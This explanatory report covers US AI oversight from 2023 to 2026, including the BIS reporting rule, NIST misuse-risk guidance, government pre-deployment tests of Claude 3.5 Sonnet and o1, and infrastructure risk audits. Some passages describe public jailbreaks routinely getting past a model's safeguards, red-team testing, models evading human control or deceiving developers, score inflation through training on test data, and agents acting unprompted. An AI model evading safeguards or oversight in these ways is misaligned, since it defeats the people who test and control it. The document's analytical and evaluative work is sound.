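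The draft rule was also unclear about open-source projects. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, described an American who contributes to a large project in her spare time without knowing who started it, where they live or what they plan next. The draft didn't say whether she would have to file anything if the project crossed the threshold. Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) added that a collaborative project may have no clear owner, so nobody could easily answer questions about who owned or possessed the weights. Mozilla also asked when an idea becomes a plan, since a start-up may discuss a huge run long before it has the money.

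With the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, these were mostly problems for the future. Volunteers could not pay for a training run that large, and a company that planned to publish its weights could still report as the developer. Mozilla's questions would have been urgent at lower thresholds. Mozilla wanted BIS to review the thresholds at least every six months so that the rule would continue to cover only frontier models. MIRI also wanted regular reviews, but thought that better algorithms might require BIS to lower the thresholds.

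### The power BIS relied on

None of the three trade associations disputed BIS's authority to collect reports. The legal challenge came mainly from scholars and concerned section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" that is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. The section expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A 2012 executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which had passed it on to BIS.

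BIS had to justify asking about AI models' red-team results in a survey of defense capacity. In the Federal Register, it argued that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that foundation models could make these products much more capable. The government therefore needs to know how many American companies can build such models and whether it should support more development. It also needs to know how developers test their models, because one that fails unpredictably in military use could kill people, and how they secure them, because a hostile state could tamper with a poorly protected model. Finally, adversaries might use such models themselves, so the government needs to know about the models' dangerous abilities to prepare defenses.

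In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argued that this power does not extend that far. The president can use Section 705 only to carry out the rest of the Act, whose purpose is to ensure that the country can obtain goods it needs for national defense. The statute defines national defense through programmes such as military and energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and does not include general worries about AI's possible effects on society.

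Mehra also argued that earlier presidents had used the Act to respond to shortages or other concrete needs, whereas AI was a booming industry. Truman used it to expand industry during the Korean War, Reagan used it for rare earth minerals and microelectronics, and Trump and Biden used it for medical supplies and vaccines during the pandemic. The AI reports looked to her like preparation for future regulation. She thought courts might apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before claiming a power of great economic or political importance. She added that a president should have to show a direct link, or "nexus", between each reporting requirement and the Act's purpose, as a federal appeals court had required in a case about government procurement.

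The brief's strongest argument concerns the survey's purpose. Raimondo and Buchanan had described the survey as a check on public safety, and a court could have read BIS's later references to tanks and satellites as a justification written after the fact. Some supporters made this argument harder to rebut. MIRI wanted BIS to collect information that could help "prevent or halt dangerous AI development", including companies' procedures for shutting down a training run, which would be difficult to explain as part of a study of what industry can supply.

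Other parts of Mehra's argument are weaker. Mehra said the reporting section had aims such as fighting discrimination and labelling AI-generated content, but section 4.2(a) required nothing of the kind. The examples of vaccines and minerals involve the Act's powers to direct production, whereas BIS was using a separate power to gather information. Its ordinary surveys already cover research, investment and technology in industries that have no shortage. The major questions doctrine would also be awkward to apply to a rule that covered at most 15 companies and let them train and release whatever they liked. Mehra warned that compliance might delay products, but the proposal contained no waiting period.

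She also accepted that courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to protect the country against foreign adversaries. Much of BIS's reasoning already relied on a similar argument. The disagreement was therefore about which kinds of AI reporting the Act could support. Counting developers and clusters resembles an ordinary industrial survey, and security questions have an evident defense purpose. The fourth topic was the most open to legal challenge because it had no clear limit.

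Defenders of the rule also sought a stronger legal basis for it. The Center for AI Policy advised BIS to mention critical infrastructure, which appears in both the Act's definition of national defense and Biden's order, and urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. A statute would have settled the question of authority and been harder for the next president to undo.

### Compelled reports and free speech

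Congress could not have settled every objection, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. US courts usually accept rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, a principle from the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision. They are much stricter when a rule makes a company give its view on a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided a week before BIS published its proposal, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

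BIS mostly wanted facts, namely the number of operations, the cluster used and the test results. Companies would also have answered in confidence, without having to tell their customers anything. Both features make the objection weaker than it was in the California case. The objection is stronger against questions that ask a company to judge how dangerous its model is, or what risks it poses to the nation, because experts disagree about the answers. BIS could have reduced the legal risk by asking for test data and leaving the judgement to officials. A rule that made companies publish such judgements would be more vulnerable to challenge.

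### What became of the proposal

No court had to decide these questions, because the proposal had not become a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In September 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department's spring agenda of pending regulations still listed the proposal at the "Final Rule Stage". This listing is weak evidence that BIS meant to finish the rule, since the order that required it had been revoked months earlier.

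As of 2026, the available record contains neither a final rule on quarterly reports nor a formal notice withdrawing the proposal. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* explains that the federal agenda counts a withdrawn rule as "completed" in the next edition. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary of a later Commerce agenda, does not mention the proposal among pending, completed or withdrawn rules. But the summary covers only regulations that affect international trade, so the omission does not prove a withdrawal. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) describes a draft that Commerce withdrew in March 2026, but that draft concerned permits for exporting AI chips, not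 quarterly reports.

The proposed rule cited both Biden's order and the 2012 order that delegates the survey power. Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training, but did not itself take away BIS's power to survey the industry.

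## 2023–2025: standards for assessing the risks of a model

The reports that BIS wanted would have included developers' test results, whose reliability depends on how well the tests are designed. If a company asks its chatbot twenty questions about pathogens and the chatbot refuses to answer any of them, the company can truthfully report that it found nothing dangerous, even if a patient user could get the answers by rewording the questions. Executive Order 14110 called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems, and gave much of the work to NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

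### The parts of a risk assessment

NIST treats risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how large it would be. To estimate the risk from a model, a developer needs:

- a threat scenario, which sets out who might misuse the model, what steps they would take and what harm would follow;
- a measured capability, meaning how well the model performs those steps or helps a person perform them;
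- the strength of the safeguards, meaning how much skill and time it takes to get past them;
- an estimate of likelihood and harm, compared with what would happen without the model;
- a decision rule, which fixes how much risk is too much and what the developer will then do.

In a hypothetical example, ten groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, each with a 1% chance of success, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 a year. Unrestricted help from a new model would raise each group's chance to 3% and the expected number to 0.3. The model's marginal risk, the part it adds, is then 0.2 attacks a year. If safeguards keep half the groups from getting any help, the expected number is 5 × 0.03 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.2, and the model still adds 0.1 attacks a year, which is the residual risk.

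Laboratory tests can help estimate the 3% and one-half figures, but not the number of groups, which intelligence agencies are more likely to know than a software company. Tests also cannot settle whether 0.1 extra attacks a year is tolerable, because that depends on how many people an attack would kill and what the model is good for.

### NIST's general framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, nine months before Biden's order. The framework is voluntary and meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, such as who in the company may delay a release. "Map" means working out where people will use a system and whom it could harm. "Measure" covers testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding which to deal with first and acting on them. The framework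 applies equally to a hospital's scheduling software and a frontier model, so it offers little help with any particular danger. It also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

NIST released a companion volume, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), on 26 July 2024. In it, Autio, Schwartz and colleagues list twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

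- information that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- confabulation, or confidently stated falsehoods;
- dangerous, violent or hateful content;
- leaks of personal data;
- environmental damage;
- harmful bias and uniformity of outputs;
- unhealthy relations between people and AI, such as excessive trust;
- disinformation;
- weaker computer security, including easier cyberattacks;
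- infringement of intellectual property;
- obscene or abusive images;
- faulty components from suppliers.

The profile suggests just over 200 actions to address these risks. NIST finished both documents, and both remain voluntary. The list covers many risks, but only the entries on weapons and computer security correspond closely to the dangers that defined a dual-use foundation model for Biden's reporting duty. It has no separate entry for a model escaping human control.

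### The drafts on deliberate misuse

The guidance closest to what BIS needed is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1. The institute was a new unit of NIST. It published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, with seven objectives for developers:

| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify misuse risk | Before training, forecast the model's abilities from similar models already in use, describe the threats, and estimate the likelihood and impact of each |
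| 2. Plan | Match each dangerous ability to safeguards, budget time and staff for them, and decide what to do if they prove inadequate |
| 3. Protect the model | Assess the risk of theft, including by employees, and adjust or halt development if that risk rises |
| 4. Measure | Test dangerous abilities during and after training, and have red teams attack the safeguards |
| 5. Mitigate before release | Add safeguards, estimate the residual risk, and change or delay the release if it is too high |
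| 6. Monitor and respond | Watch for misuse, rehearse responses, and protect and reward outsiders who report flaws |
| 7. Disclose | Publish regular reports on risks and tests, and share verified cases of misuse with other developers |

The work under the first three objectives starts before or during training, so a developer that followed them would have had a written forecast of its model's dangers by the time it notified BIS of a training run. Officials would have learned more from this forecast than from a count of training operations, although the institute lists the difficulty of predicting a model's abilities among the main obstacles to this work.

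AI 800-1 covers only deliberate misuse and excludes accidents. It would not cover a model that deceived its developer without anyone telling it to, even though Biden's order had listed evasion of human control as one of three examples of danger.

The second draft addressed some of the comments on the first. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed new guidance for other businesses in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores, and more detail on when to take which steps. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that promotes open AI, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The institute also added appendices on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks.

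NIST published its draft *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* five days before President Trump revoked the order behind it, and gave the public until 15 March 2025 to comment. Werner (2024) later updated his article, *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, to describe the project as still active in August 2025. By late 2026, there was no sign of a final version or a formal withdrawal.

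### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans to build a model somewhat stronger than the one it already sells, and wants to know whether the new model would help someone carry out a biological attack.

The assessment begins with the existing model, which the institute calls a proxy model. The developer looks at how useful working biologists find it, whether anyone has tried to misuse it, and how often the safeguards failed. The developer then uses these findings to forecast that the new model will probably be able to help beginners when their laboratory work goes wrong.

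The developer then writes a threat profile. The institute's examples include an actor, a lone person or small group with malicious intent but limited expertise and resources, and a scenario, the release of a known transmissible agent. The developer lists the tasks such an actor would have to complete and marks those where a model could make a difference. A model's advice may help with planning and troubleshooting, but it cannot supply materials or a laboratory. Government specialists can correct the profile because they know about past plots that no company has heard of.

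Before testing, the developer also writes down its decision rule. The rule might be that if the model helps beginners substantially more than a search engine does, nobody outside the company will get access until a well-resourced red team has failed to defeat the safeguards. The institute doesn't supply this rule or define "substantially".

Developers start with the tests that are easiest to run, such as multiple-choice biology questions. If the model scores far below experts on these, the developer has fairly good evidence that it won't be much help with harder practical work, and may stop there. If the score is close to the experts', the developer needs more demanding tests, such as asking specialists to grade detailed written answers. The most direct test is an uplift study, in which beginners attempt a harmless procedure that requires similar skills, some with the model and some without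 it.

Even an uplift study can be inconclusive. Say that 20 beginners use the model with its safeguards switched off and 8 of them succeed, while 5 of another 20 succeed with only the internet. The gain is 40% − 25% = 15 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might shift the result, is:

√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.15, or 15 points

The true effect could plausibly be anything from a modest hindrance to a gain of more than 40 percentage points. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to 6 to 24 points. That would be clear evidence of some help, but the trial would require 400 volunteers and a great deal of laboratory time.

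A red team then attacks the finished product. The team gets a harmless goal that is at least as easy as the dangerous one, and as much information about the safeguards as a real attacker could find. The developer compares the team's skills and time with those of the attackers in the threat profile. If the team is weaker than those attackers might be, the developer gives it extra access or makes its task easier.

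Finally, the developer compares the residual risk with its rule. The institute advises leaving a margin of safety because attackers will keep learning after the release, with a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. The developer might limit access to vetted laboratories or postpone the launch. It should be most cautious about publishing the weights, because it cannot undo that.

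### Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

Under AI 800-1, developers assess their own models. On 29 August 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced agreements that let it run tests itself. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI would each give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and it would work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements, which were memoranda of understanding, were not legally binding.

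That autumn, the two institutes published joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both companies received the initial findings before they released the models. The Sonnet results became public on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that, in testing Sonnet, staff first ran the tests on practice tasks, read the transcripts for faults that might be holding the model back, and corrected the prompts and software. Then they ran the full set. In many tasks the model had to act as an agent. A program sent the model a description of the task, ran the command it proposed on an isolated computer, showed it the output and prompted it for the next step, until the model succeeded or ran out of turns. The testers compared each model with several already on the market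 to see what it would add.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet 3.5 | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
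| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much. On the American hacking challenges, Sonnet trailed by one task out of 40 and o1 led by four. With so few tasks, each score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. The best comparison score for general reasoning rose from 35% in the Sonnet round to 58% in the o1 round, even though o1-preview, which achieved the higher score, was among the comparison models both times. The most likely explanation is that the testers had changed the tasks or the software around the model.

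For the biology tests, the American testers used multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public set that tests practical research skills and includes scores from human experts. Without tools, Sonnet did much worse than the experts in every category except reading tables. When the testers gave it ordinary software for analysing DNA, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A developer that tested only the model without tools would have missed this. In the report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that scores generally fell when they removed the answer choices from some of the questions, which suggests that models had been getting some right by elimination. The British institute did not publish its biology findings for either model.

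The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that publicly known jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering forbidden questions, got past the tested version's safeguards in most cases. British testers, who also used jailbreaks of their own, got past them routinely. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* says the biology and safeguard results together revealed "significant shortcomings". The safeguard result supports that conclusion better than the biology result does, because anyone could look up the public jailbreaks, whereas a high score on multiple-choice questions about DNA is weak evidence of success in a laboratory. The American testers were unsure what o1's biology scores meant for real-world risk and recommended uplift studies to find out.

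Both reports include a warning that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe to release. The institutes measured capabilities and, for one model, safeguards. They did not estimate the likelihood of an attack or apply a decision rule, so the companies alone decided whether to release the models.

### Objections and replies

Critics could fairly object that AI 800-1 sets no common standard of acceptable risk. Under it, a developer should show that a release falls within "the organization's risk tolerances", so two companies with identical evidence could reach opposite decisions and both comply. In its defence, a technical agency has no mandate to decide how much danger the public should bear, and others can at least dispute the reasons a company records. But the approach is reasonable only if someone else sets the limit, and no US law did so in 2025.

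The focus on marginal risk adds to the difficulty. The baseline reasonably includes information that anyone can find in a library, but the institute also counts existing AI models as part of it. If each new model helps attackers only slightly more than the last, all of them can pass while the total danger grows.

SIIA, the software trade association, objected that nobody could yet measure misuse risk well enough to follow some of the advice, and asked the institute to label those practices "aspirational". The institute conceded much of this in a footnote to the second draft, writing that where the science is immature, the practices may only help a developer move towards an objective. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked for the guidance to separate predictable risks from those that depend on how people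 use a model, and to include a way to report misuse after release. Such reports would also help with the measurement problem SIIA raised, because developers could check their forecasts against them.

Another objection is that a test can show that a model is able to do something but cannot prove that it isn't, because the tester may not have asked in the right way. A model with a true success rate of 26% per attempt would still fail ten attempts in a row about 5% of the time, so a tester who sees ten failures cannot confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, an attacker who can try fifty times would almost certainly succeed. Better prompts, tools or further training might raise the rate even higher. The institutes acknowledged that their results might understate what the models could do, because they had spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost.

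The best approach is to test a model on something easier than the real threat. If a model cannot find an obvious flaw in ten lines of code, it is unlikely to break into a well-defended network, so testers don't have to simulate the network. AI 800-1 recommends such tests, along with a margin of safety for whatever the testers missed. This works well for weak models, but as models improve, they pass the easy tests. Developers must then rely on expensive studies and on safeguards, which the institute describes as often brittle.

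Finally, these standards and tests were voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include all frontier companies. The institutes published their joint tests anyway, but a developer outside the agreements could have released a comparable model without any government testing. Supporters of voluntary guidance can reply that NIST can revise it as methods improve, while a law based on the tests of 2024 would soon have been out of date. But lawmakers can require companies to assess risks without prescribing the tests, as the European Union and several US states have since done.

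### What NIST has issued since

The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and its publications shifted from managing misuse to measuring performance. On 30 January 2026 it released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. In it, NIST also promises guidelines for other kinds of test. Researchers at Princeton University responded with findings on the reliability of AI agents.

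In February 2026 NIST published a technical report, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all the similar questions someone might have asked. Two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. The second usually matters more for a risk assessment, because an attacker won't ask only the questions in the benchmark.

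Developers can also inflate a score, deliberately or not, by training on the test questions. A NIST programme that began in July 2026 grades models on data they have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

The same month, an international network of government testing bodies (NAAIMES), which includes the American one, completed its first guide to good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide left out how to interpret results, red-team tests of safeguards and the special problems of testing agents (NAAIMES, 2026). A developer needs all three to decide from a benchmark score whether to release a model.

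By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is now the federal government's term for AI. The center and two security agencies issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. The practices cover some of what AI 800-1 had excluded.

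On 24 November 2026 CAISSI released a draft on uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person do something harmful or useful, the same question as in the worked example. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

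## 2023–2025: assessing AI risks to critical infrastructure

A developer can test whether its model finds flaws in software, but that test does not show whether a town could lose its water. The risk also depends on which programs control the pumps, whether staff can run them by hand and how quickly someone would notice a fault. Utilities and the agencies that work with them have this knowledge, which developers mostly lack. Biden's order therefore gave tasks to both developers and federal agencies. The text in the Federal Register lists "the protection of critical infrastructure" among the purposes of the developers' reports, and section 4.3 set tasks for the agencies that deal with power, water, finance, health care and other essential services.

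US law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal policy divides it into 16 sectors, each with at least one lead agency, known as a sector risk management agency. For example, the Treasury leads for finance and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) leads for 11 sectors, according to MeriTalk, and shares some with other agencies.

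In practice, the sector agencies and the Commerce Department worked separately. The agencies' first risk assessments were due at the end of January 2024, only days after BIS sent its survey to developers. Developers had 30 days to reply, so the agencies could not have used their answers in them. Neither section 4.2 nor section 4.3 required the Commerce Department to pass the answers on later.

### Attacks with AI, attacks on AI, and failures

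In December 2023, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, gave the sector agencies a preliminary list of risk categories. A water utility can illustrate all of these categories.

In an attack that uses AI, a criminal might have a model write convincing emails that trick an engineer at a water utility into revealing a password. This can happen even if the utility uses no AI itself. An attack on an AI system is possible only if the utility has one, such as software that adjusts the chlorine dose automatically. An intruder could feed that software false sensor readings until it adds too much or too little chlorine.

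AI can fail because of flaws in its design or use, even without an attacker. For example, software trained on data from wet years might misjudge demand in a drought. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which CISA co-wrote, warns that models can gradually stop matching the physical process they describe and that AI can bypass safety procedures.

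The developers' reports were most relevant to attacks that use AI, since red-team results indicate whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The other two risks can come from programs far too small to reach any compute threshold. Sector agencies told DHS that the most common uses of AI in infrastructure were predictive, mostly in work that was already partly automated. Training a model to predict when a pump will fail takes far fewer than 10^26 operations. Without the sector assessments, federal officials would have learned little about much of the AI that utilities and hospitals were using.

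### The tasks and their deadlines

| Task in section 4.3(a) | Responsible | Deadline | Result by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of AI in each sector, then repeat at least yearly | Sector agencies and regulators | 90 days (late January 2024) | Agencies delivered the first round |
| Report publicly on how financial firms can manage AI-related cybersecurity risks | Treasury | 150 days (28 March 2024) | Published on 27 March 2024 |
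| Build NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for owners and operators | DHS | 180 days (27 April 2024) | Dated 26 April and released on 29 April 2024 |
| Take steps to make the guidelines, or parts of them, mandatory | National security adviser and budget director, with the agencies | 240 days after the guidelines (late December 2024) | No known mandate |
| Set up an AI Safety and Security Board | DHS | None | Announced in April 2024 |

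The section's other half told the Defense Department and DHS to try out AI for finding and fixing flaws in government software.

Only the fourth task could have led to binding rules for operators, but the order could only "encourage" independent regulators to take part. These include the federal commissions that oversee interstate electricity, nuclear plants and communications, sectors where mandatory rules might have mattered most.

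### What the Treasury learned from banks

The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) draws on 42 interviews that officials held in late 2023 with financial firms of all sizes, trade associations and technology suppliers. The findings reflect what the interviewees believed, and the Treasury did not measure how much AI the firms used.

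Many firms had used AI against fraud and intruders for years and managed its risks within their existing programmes. Some doubted that these programmes could cope with generative AI, and firms appeared to be adopting it cautiously. The Treasury thought attackers would probably have the advantage at first. Many industry experts, though, were less worried and expected to handle most of the new risks like those of any other computer system.

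The most useful finding was a gap in fraud data between large and small banks. One large firm had trained models on its own records and cut fraud by an estimated 50%. Small banks had too few records to do the same, and there was no clearinghouse where firms of all sizes could quickly share them. The Treasury expected criminals blocked by a large bank to move on to smaller ones. A large bank that assessed only its own risks would miss this effect, which is a good reason to assess a whole sector as well as the firms in it.

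The people interviewed did not agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant, and some complained that suppliers described their products misleadingly. The Treasury recommended a common vocabulary and a version of NIST's framework for finance (Mintz, *Treasury Department Warns Financial Institutions to Prepare for AI-Age Fraud*, 2024). It imposed no requirements (CyberScoop, *Treasury report calls out cyber risks to financial sector fueled by AI*), and the order had asked only for best practices. The Treasury also left financial stability for later study, although the danger of many firms failing together is a large part of what makes finance critical.

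### Guidelines for operators

CISA drew on the January sector assessments to write the April 2024 DHS guidelines. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* reports that the agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, including spotting unusual events and guarding buildings. Operators used AI less for tasks with more uncertain results, such as forecasting and simulation.

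The guidelines apply the four functions of NIST's framework to infrastructure. For the water utility, "govern" could mean naming a manager responsible for the chlorine software, and "map" would mean finding out which decisions the software makes without human approval. To "measure" the risk, staff could regularly compare its doses with laboratory samples. They could "manage" the risk by limiting how far the software can change the dose and keeping a manual control.

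A utility that buys its software cannot do all of this alone. According to Duo, DHS advised operators to identify where they depend on AI vendors and to agree with those vendors on who is responsible for each safeguard. The advice is sensible, but a small utility has little power to make a large vendor accept its terms.

### The board and its framework

DHS tried to settle some of these responsibilities through the AI Safety and Security Board, which had 22 members, according to ClearanceJobs. They included technology and infrastructure executives, academics, civil rights leaders, and state and local officials. DHS and the board published a framework on 14 November 2024 that divided responsibilities by role (Akin Gump, *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, 2024).

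Under the Department of Homeland Security's framework for AI in critical infrastructure, cloud providers were to secure the data centres and watch for suspicious activity. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) describes the roles of developers and operators. Developers were to build in security from the start and test models for dangerous capabilities. Operators were to protect the systems they ran, tell the public how they used AI, and share information on its performance with developers. The framework also made recommendations for civil society groups and governments.

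Information from operators would have shown developers how a model behaves after two years in a control room. A developer's tests before release cannot show this, and the quarterly reports that BIS had proposed would not have shown it either, because they would have come from developers.

Morrison Foerster (2025) saw the division by role as an advance on earlier, more general federal guidance. But the framework was voluntary, and Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure* quotes Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security, on the good it could do "if widely adopted". Technology companies had helped write the advice addressed to them, which probably made them more willing to follow it, though it also gave them a chance to keep out anything costly.

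### The audit of the sector assessments

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, spent most of 2024 examining the first round of sector assessments. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published on 18 December, covers all 17 assessments that the nine lead agencies had submitted, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for elections, which are part of the government facilities sector. GAO drew six criteria from existing federal guidance and checked them with its own experts and outside ones, including some at DHS.

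| What an assessment should do | How the 17 assessments did |
|---|---|
| Document its method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 fully |
| Identify potential risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk, combining likelihood with magnitude of harm | None fully |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
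| Match those measures to particular risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

Agencies did well at listing where a sector used AI, what might go wrong and what precautions existed, such as backup systems and a switch to shut off a compromised AI. Only one assessment estimated how likely any of the harms were, and none measured both likelihood and magnitude. Without those estimates, an agency has no good way to decide which precautions to pay for first.

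Suppose an agency is comparing two dangers to water utilities. Emails written with AI have a 20% chance each year of causing a $5 million shutdown, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. Tampering with treatment software would cost $200 million but has only a 0.1% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $200,000 a year. An agency that looked only at the size of the harm would put the tampering first, although the expected loss from the emails is five times as large. An agency that compared expected losses might still give extra weight to a disaster, but it would do so knowingly.

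The agencies had some excuse. They told GAO that 90 days was too short and that they had little data on how their sectors used AI. CISA officials added that the technology was so new that there were few past incidents on which to base estimates. A precise percentage would have implied more certainty than the evidence supported. In the example, if the true chance of tampering could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, the expected loss could be anywhere from $20,000 to $2 million, and either danger could rank higher.

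This is a good reason not to give exact likelihoods, but an agency could still have given a range, or sorted risks into "likely" and "unlikely" with reasons. The agencies' main difficulty was probably the DHS template, which most said they had followed. It did not include likelihood, an overall level of risk, or a match between risks and precautions.

Lack of contact with industry does not seem to have been the cause. Of the 18 private-sector councils that answered GAO's questions, 17 said the agency for their sector had asked for their views. GAO did not reveal which sectors had stronger or weaker assessments because the assessments may contain sensitive information.

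In August 2024, CISA issued a new template that required agencies to match precautions to uses of AI and include some percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. CISA officials said the November framework addressed impact but not likelihood. GAO recommended that DHS quickly fix its guidance and share it with every sector agency. DHS agreed and promised to make the additions by 31 March 2025.

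### After January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, days before the second round of sector assessments was due. It is unclear whether any agency delivered one. A 2021 statute still requires the lead agencies to assess risks to their sectors, but only the order required them to examine AI separately every year.

DHS missed its March 2025 deadline for better guidance. According to a note later added to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the recommendation was still open in February 2026. DHS explained that a March 2025 executive order had led it to pause an April 2024 presidential memorandum on infrastructure security while officials reviewed federal policy. Its new target was 31 March 2027, more than three years after the first assessments.

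The deadline for the plan to make the guidelines mandatory passed about four weeks before the revocation, and the plan is not known to have produced any regulation. Operators can still follow the guidelines and the November framework.

The board lost its members first, on 20 January 2025, when the acting secretary of homeland security removed everyone serving on the department's advisory committees. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes the phrase "eliminating the misuse of resources" from his memo. In a letter of protest, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers, but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss these without replacements ready.

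Secretary Kristi Noem then abolished the board itself, effective 7 March. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cites the same part of homeland security law that Biden's order had told the department to use in creating the board. The notice also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (Friedman, 2025) described the council as an important way for government and industry to work together on cybersecurity. Losing the council may matter more for future risk assessments than losing the board, because agencies need information from operators about their use of AI.

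### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration set out its own approach to infrastructure in *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. It proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which companies and officials in different sectors would warn one another of AI-related threats. The financial sector has had a similar centre for cyberthreats since 1999. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* lists other proposals, including standards for secure AI in defence and intelligence agencies and new instructions from CISA on responding to incidents involving AI.

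The plan also urged infrastructure operators to use AI to defend themselves. CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* notes that the plan recognised the risk of attackers manipulating those defensive systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the government would offer operators more guidance on protecting their AI from hackers.

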